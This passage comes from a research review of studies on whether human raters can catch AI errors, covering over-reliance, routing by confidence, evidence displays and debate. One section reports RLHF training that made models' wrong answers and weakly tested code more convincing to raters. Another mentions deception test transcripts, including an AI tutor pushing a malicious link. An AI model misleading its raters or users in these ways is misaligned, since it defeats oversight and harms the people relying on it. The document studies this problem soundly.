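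Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues and found signs of the strategy. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were also less likely to be right if they had sent more than one message. A second dataset showed the same pattern, but the story questions did not. We'd expect this pattern if people often answered from their own knowledge or accepted the model's first reply. But people presumably also ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning was useless.

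Compared with copying every answer, the strategy gains a rater

share of questions she answers herself × (her accuracy on them − the model's accuracy on them)

With the figures above, the gain is 43% × (100% − 57%), or about 18 points. If the model were right on 95% of those questions, she would gain only 2 points. If she were also right only 90% of the time when she thought she knew the answer, she would lose 2 points. The strategy therefore stops working as models become more accurate than their raters. It can't help on a wholly unfamiliar task, where she has no answers of her own to keep.

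### Questioning on unfamiliar tasks

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment designed so that participants would know few of the answers. They gave each of 192 crowdworkers four two-option questions: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Each participant's set included exactly three questions that the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

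Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The instructions also included the strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants. People first gave a probability for each option, then questioned the model without searching the web, and finally gave their updated probabilities. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have got 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. The difference was statistically significant.

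Participants could partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On average, they multiplied their odds in favour of the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong, so they still moved towards wrong answers, but less far. Someone who knew only that the model was right three times out of four would have multiplied their odds by 3 in both cases.

Participants' final answers were correct on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. But their overall accuracy implies that they missed about 103 of the 576 questions it got right, so they lost more by departing from the model's answers than they gained.

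### What the successful raters did

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a participant answered correctly although the model's direct answer had been wrong.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant found contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the correct answer during the conversation | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
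| The participant seems to have chosen the opposite of what they intended | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant broke the rules and used an outside source | 1 |

In the 20 conversations where the model supported the correct answer, participants could succeed just by following it. The 40 conversations where participants made progress by probing amount to about a fifth of the questions the model had got wrong.

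A non-expert can spot contradictions in a model's replies because it takes no legal knowledge to see that a contract can't both need a signature and not need one. But she can't tell which reply is wrong, just as she can't when two advisers disagree. A weak model may also contradict itself after giving a right answer, which could be one reason participants abandoned so many right answers.

The researchers also tried to teach these strategies to an AI. They showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from each participant and told it to imitate that person's questioning on 72 new questions. Its accuracy was 75% without help, and the best participant's conversations raised it to 84.9%. That participant had written unusually long exchanges, and Recchia and colleagues suspect the extra length simply gave the model more chance to reconsider. Luck could also explain much of the gain, since this was the best of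 192 results on only 72 questions.

Contradictions may become less useful for finding errors as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and had it answer each one 15 more times. They called an error *self-consistent* if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, both now outdated, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors. If this pattern holds for newer models, a rater who repeats her question will catch a smaller share of their errors.

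A rater might do better to ask a different model. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which one Qwen model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. But these were trivia and science questions with short answers, and different models may share more mistakes on other kinds of tasks.

### Arguments for both answers

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe and to give it too much weight. A rater who expects a model to be right may notice details that fit its answer and miss those that don't. To counter this, Recchia and colleagues had half of their 192 participants read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each option, before questioning it.

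Participants who saw the arguments moved less towards the model's answer than those who didn't, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but their improvement over their first guesses was not significantly larger. Their final probabilities were also further from the truth on average. Recchia and colleagues explain that the group without the arguments put more confidence in the model, which was usually right.

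The researchers had not planned the comparison that showed a benefit when the model was wrong, so it needs repeating. If the benefit appears again, the method would suit a rater whose main job is to catch errors. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, applies the same idea more thoroughly.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The crowdworkers had no way to check anything outside the conversation. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, better pay and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-option questions each, over several weeks, on law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, participants gave a probability and then read an answer with reasoning from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They updated their probability, researched the question online for about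 20 minutes, and then gave a final probability.

Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a sentence about crying at a funeral, it suggested looking up the Lojban words for crying and screaming. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Subject experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

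Both groups therefore ended up about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer without doing any research. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even in a later wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it.

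A rater can reason correctly and still become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer rests on five true claims, while a wrong one rests on four true claims and one false one. A rater who starts out 75% confident checks two of the five at random. If the answer is wrong, there is a 60% chance that both claims she checks are true. Finding two true claims multiplies her odds by 1 ÷ 0.6, so she should now be about 83% confident. The other 40% of the time, she finds the false claim and her confidence should fall to zero. Across many wrong answers, her average confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 50%.

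Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they must have given some of the evidence too much weight. Confirmation bias is a plausible reason. Another possibility is that web pages contained the same mistakes as GPT-4 and participants trusted them too much. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare these participants with people who research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

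Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who used the web without any AI. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but it varied far more from person to person. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people is weak evidence, but seeing the AI's answer first may have helped poor researchers and held back good ones. An employer could test this by having some raters do their research before they see the answer.

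### Training that makes errors more convincing

Those studies used models as their developers had released them. If developers train a model on raters' approval, it could also learn which errors raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after such training. The study used Llama-2-7B for questions about stories and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming problems. Both models are tiny by the standards of late 2026.

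For the stories, 35 people experienced in reading tasks had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the text in front of them. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run tests. Wen and colleagues trained the story model in two ways, one using a reward model that imitated people's judgments of arguments about such stories and the other using a reward model based on the general preferences of chatbot users.

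| | Raters' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training the models raised raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance.

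Raters checked the work at least as much after the models were trained as before, but their usual checks no longer worked. Those judging the stories used the full three minutes both times, and those judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. Before training, the story model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model's code was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that raters tried. One of its programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easier to find.

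There is good reason to doubt that ordinary training does this to the same extent. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined Wen and colleagues' code and found that the reward model for the story task never received the stories. The model being trained received only a short opening extract, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score only by making its answers sound correct.

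When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested these changes only with the general reward and did not repeat the experiment with human raters. The programming setup also cut off some problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this truncation explained most of the result.

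Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers have to shorten texts, and that hiding the stories from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check long documents. Their defence is partly convincing for unfamiliar tasks, where raters may be unable to check an answer even with the full text. The story results are therefore better evidence of what could happen when nobody involved in training can recognise a right answer than of what usually happens. They also show that people approve more wrong answers when the arguments for them are more convincing, whatever caused the model to write those arguments.

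### From older models to newer ones

The findings most likely to hold for the models of late 2026 are those about people's habits. People who gave too much weight to supporting evidence when they checked GPT-4 would probably do the same with a newer model. Jones and colleagues, who used GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were best at resisting an AI's persuasion, so choosing raters with this trait might help. They also found that flattery was the strategy most closely linked to successful persuasion, and newer models can presumably flatter too.

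The rate at which raters catch errors is much less likely to carry over to newer models. Bowman and colleagues' participants could use the model's poor arithmetic as a clue, and Recchia and colleagues' participants could use its inconsistent answers. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, but does not show experimentally, that errors in AI-generated research may not resemble the human errors that reviewers know how to look for, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct. However, better models could also make checking easier, for example by giving accurate quotations or explaining difficult steps more clearly.

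Raters may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this pattern among people labelling targets in images. In one of its experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the images, and combining several people's judgments didn't help. If each person independently misses a target 55% of the time, a majority of three will miss it about 57% of the time. This evidence comes from images rather than AI answers, but a rater who has approved fifty good answers in a row may well stop expecting a bad one.

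Even an alert rater may introduce more errors than they correct. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants were right on about 82% of the questions the model had got right and 38% of those it had got wrong. At those rates, raters checking a model that was right 98% of the time would score about 81%. For every 100 questions, they would correct fewer than one error and get about 18 questions wrong that the model had got right. They would probably override a better model less often, but they would then also catch fewer of its errors.

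It would be hard to measure how well raters find errors when a model makes only about two per 100 answers. A rater would have to judge 300 answers to see about six errors. Researchers could save time by adding errors on purpose, but errors would then be more common than in real work, and raters would probably find a larger share of them.

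## Which kinds of assistance improve reliance?

A good model's errors are rare and hard to spot, but whoever employs the raters can choose which answers they check and what help they get. As the used-car experiment showed, some kinds of help raise accuracy only by making raters accept more of the AI's answers.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowdworkers fact-check 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as correct.

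The crowdworkers' assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this verdict, so if 24 of 30 valid runs gave the verdict "accurate", its confidence was 80%.

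The researchers compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant, and the others saw different parts of its output, ranging from only the search results to the full output, including the confidence figure. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, and its verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
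|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.)

Quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than people working alone. Showing a verdict with a confidence figure also led to over-reliance. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on sentences the assistant got wrong, but that drop could be due to chance.

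People who worked alone, without seeing the assistant's verdicts, agreed with 71% of its right verdicts and 39% of its wrong ones. This 33-point gap reflects their own ability to check facts. The gap widened to 43 points when raters saw quotations, but was about 31 points when they also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts. Raters who saw all three agreed with the assistant more often than people working alone, but were no better at telling when it was right.

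People who saw the reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them even though every display warned that its contents could be misleading. The same happened in a further test, in which the researchers offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to anyone who reached 80% accuracy.

The assistant's quotations could be sound even when its verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of over-reliance ignores this possibility, which may also explain why the quotations worked so well without the verdict, since the verdict is often wrong on difficult sentences.

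### Sending people the uncertain answers

Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Across all 1,918 sentences in Jain and colleagues' study, the AI assistant was right 87.7% of the time and an individual unassisted rater 75.1%, so replacing all the assistant's verdicts with human ones would have lowered accuracy.

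*Routing by confidence* means using the AI's answer when its confidence is high and asking people otherwise. On the 280 least confident sentences, a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. The gain in overall accuracy is

share of answers sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

Overall accuracy rose about 1.6 points (14.6% × 10.8 points), from 87.7% to 89.3%. When raters also saw the quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

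The quotations probably don't account for all of those last two points. To collect enough ratings, the researchers had opened that round to people from the earlier experiments, so some raters had more practice. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Routing reached 90.3% accuracy with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations.

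Practised raters may have learned to find good evidence for themselves, in which case the assistant would help them little but its mistakes could still mislead them. An employer who tests a display on new raters should therefore test it again a few months later. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so routing might be slightly less accurate on new sentences.

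Routing could help with the problem of rare errors. The assistant was wrong on 12% of all the sentences but on 40% of those routed to people, so raters had more reason to stay alert. But they never saw its confident mistakes. About 125 of its roughly 236 errors were on sentences that the rule accepted without a human check.

### When low confidence is a poor guide

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on a much wider range of work in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories, web research and transcripts in which an AI assistant may have been deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model. The 420 people who answered without its help could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely.

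The researchers left out one source because GPT-5-mini answered nearly all of its questions correctly. On the 952 questions they kept for testing, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, which could easily be chance.

Even perfect routing of questions between the AI and people would have reached only about 78% accuracy, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Confidence was also a poor way to find those questions. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was particularly low compared with other questions from the same source, the model was right 37.7% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 35.2% of the time. Low confidence did identify questions the model often got wrong, but people found them hard too. By the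 formula above, sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy.

A model's confidence can therefore predict its errors well without showing when people would do better. On the deception transcripts, confidence was no better than guessing at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination was about 0.50), so recalibrating it wouldn't help. In one set of transcripts, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to people would have missed most of those errors.

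The type of question might be a better guide than confidence to whether people or the AI should judge a case. In one set of transcripts, Xu and colleagues found that people caught assistants that were trying to get somebody's email address, while GPT-5-mini caught suspicious links. An employer could send the first kind of case to people and leave the second to the AI. However, the pattern comes from reading a small number of disagreements and may not hold elsewhere.

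One of the two kinds of help tested on the lowest-confidence questions gave 46 people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each. The average participant's accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people working alone.

| | People alone | People shown two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when GPT-5-mini was right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy when GPT-5-mini was wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

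The improvement in the second row could be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people did no worse than they would have alone, which is the test Jain and colleagues used. A second check is meant to correct the model's mistakes, and the display did little to help people do that. It mostly helped them find right answers that GPT-5-mini already had.

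In the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, left the uncertain parts to people and combined the results. This method seemed to help with questions that required several separate facts, but it gave the wrong answer on all 17 deception transcripts. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get someone to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A person who checks only the parts an AI selects can miss a problem the AI didn't list.

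### Explanations or source passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared AI explanations with the passages they were based on. They asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection written to fool people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. GPT-3.5, now long outdated, read ten Wikipedia paragraphs about each claim and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

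| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| The Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both "true" and "false" | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than if they had guessed. Some said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

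Someone who cares only about overall accuracy might still choose explanations. On these figures, explanations give higher accuracy than passages when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, because the extra right answers people accept outnumber the extra wrong ones. Passages are better for raters whose job is to catch errors. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 16 people.

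Explanations from a newer model had a similar but weaker effect. When Mishra and colleagues added explanations to GPT-5.1's advice about used-car prices, acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations therefore raised accuracy but did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad. Across the experiment, participants overrode right advice about twice as many times as wrong advice.

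### Whether people read the evidence

Source passages only help people who read them, and Ding and colleagues' participants seldom checked a chatbot's citations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by letting participants click to open two short documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Of 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for all eight claims they judged, and only three never opened any.

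The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model from 2024. For each claim, participants could either use the verdict or say that it needed more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a gap of 38 points, compared with 13 points in Shaw and Nave's first study. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty, but neither detectably changed how often they used right or wrong verdicts. Participants who saw an explanation were less likely to open all the documents.

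Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed to the gap. People still used cues. They accepted 62.6% of verdicts with high stated certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had arranged the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness. The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants trusted a document more if it contained statistics.

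Participants also said how much they already knew about each claim, which made no detectable difference to the results. But after a pilot, Warren and colleagues had replaced claims that people found too familiar or too difficult to understand, so the remaining claims may not have differed enough to show an effect. The result therefore doesn't establish that evidence works equally well on unfamiliar tasks. Someone who has never heard a claim about wind turbines can still follow a short article about them, but a rater judging a proof may be unable to follow the evidence at all.

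### Explanations that rely on what the rater knows

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations work differently on easy and hard decisions. In June 2023, 200 people read short biographies and chose the profession of the person described from five options, such as surgeon or professor. They saw predictions from a simple statistical classifier, far more limited than a language model. About half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against each prediction.

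To measure difficulty, the researchers looked at how far people without AI help agreed with one another. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

Difficulty is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when 80% choose the same answer. When people are guessing among the five options, *a* is about 0.2 and difficulty is 1.

The highlights made people less likely to accept wrong predictions when the decision was easy, but not when it was hard. On the hardest biographies, the highlights may even have made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Zhang and colleagues had expected highlights to make no difference to easy decisions, since people could make those by themselves. Perhaps someone who already thinks a biography describes a professor can tell that the classifier relied on the wrong words, while someone with no opinion can see which words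 it relied on but can't judge whether they were the right ones.

The experiment measured only how people responded to wrong predictions, so the highlights might also have made them reject more correct ones. It also measured difficulty by agreement rather than accuracy, so a biography that nearly everyone misread would count as easy.

An explanation can still help with a hard problem if it makes the answer easy to check. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which such explanations reduced over-reliance on AI for harder mazes. Anyone can trace a proposed route through a maze to see if it hits a wall, even if they couldn't have found the route themselves. A layperson can rarely check a diagnosis or a legal opinion so easily, even with an explanation.

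### Debate

A single AI adviser can leave out whatever weakens its case, but in a debate, an opposing AI has a reason to point it out. The person judging the debate only has to recognise a good objection, which may be easier than thinking of one.

Jain and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on debate, including work by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024). Debate helped when the AI systems had information the judge lacked, for example because only they could read the text in question. Otherwise judges gained little, and further rounds of argument didn't help. It is therefore unclear what debate can do for a non-expert who has the same information as the AI but may not understand it, such as a layperson reading a medical paper.

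One of Jain and colleagues' ten groups saw a short form of debate, with one full case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters didn't over-rely on the assistant when it was wrong, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They had twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored much of it. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

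The two-sided explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment had a clearer effect. Compared with a single explanation, they raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when GPT-3.5's original verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. Recchia and colleagues' participants also moved less towards the AI's answer after reading arguments for both options.

One of the false claims was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. GPT-3.5's argument against the claim correctly gave his rank as fifth, while its argument for the claim only restated that he ranked third. A reader who knows nothing about baseball has no way to choose between these two confident statements. Debate can help such a reader only if the debaters support their statements with something she can check.

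### When the advice appears

Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showing that people over-rely on AI less when they must decide before seeing its advice. Mishra and colleagues add that methods like this take more effort. Answering first may also make people defend a mistake when the AI is right, though this should matter less on an unfamiliar task, where the first answer is often a guess.

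An employer could also show advice only to raters who ask for it. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, where nearly all the advice was wrong, this made little difference. Without money at stake, people got 11% of the questions right when they had to request the advice and 7% when it appeared automatically. These were separate studies, so the comparison is rough. Advice on demand also won't help raters who overrate their own knowledge, because they won't ask for it.

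### What it costs to catch more errors

Most remedies that make people accept fewer wrong answers also make them accept fewer right ones. The two-sided explanations show how large this cost can be. Compared with a single explanation, they led people to reject 21 more out of every 100 wrong verdicts, but also 14 more out of every 100 right ones. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is

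21(1 − *p*) − 14*p*

Two-sided explanations would lower people's accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 60% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 12 points, and would be worth using only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true of a drug dose, but probably not of a film recommendation. These estimates assume that people would respond to a better AI as they did to GPT-3.5.

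A few kinds of help seem to avoid this trade-off. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment and the Wikipedia passages in Si and colleagues' experiment helped people when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Payment combined with ground-truth feedback also avoided the trade-off in Shaw and Nave's third study.

The quotations and passages were in ordinary language and often contained what people needed to settle the question, advantages that a rater on an unfamiliar task may lack. The Wikipedia passages included all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of claims, and people did worse on the rest.

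People saw these quotations and passages without the AI's verdict, and its absence may matter as much as the evidence. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who did their research after reading GPT-4's answer, gained no accuracy from it. In Si and colleagues' experiment, when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who saw both the passages and the explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. The groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance.
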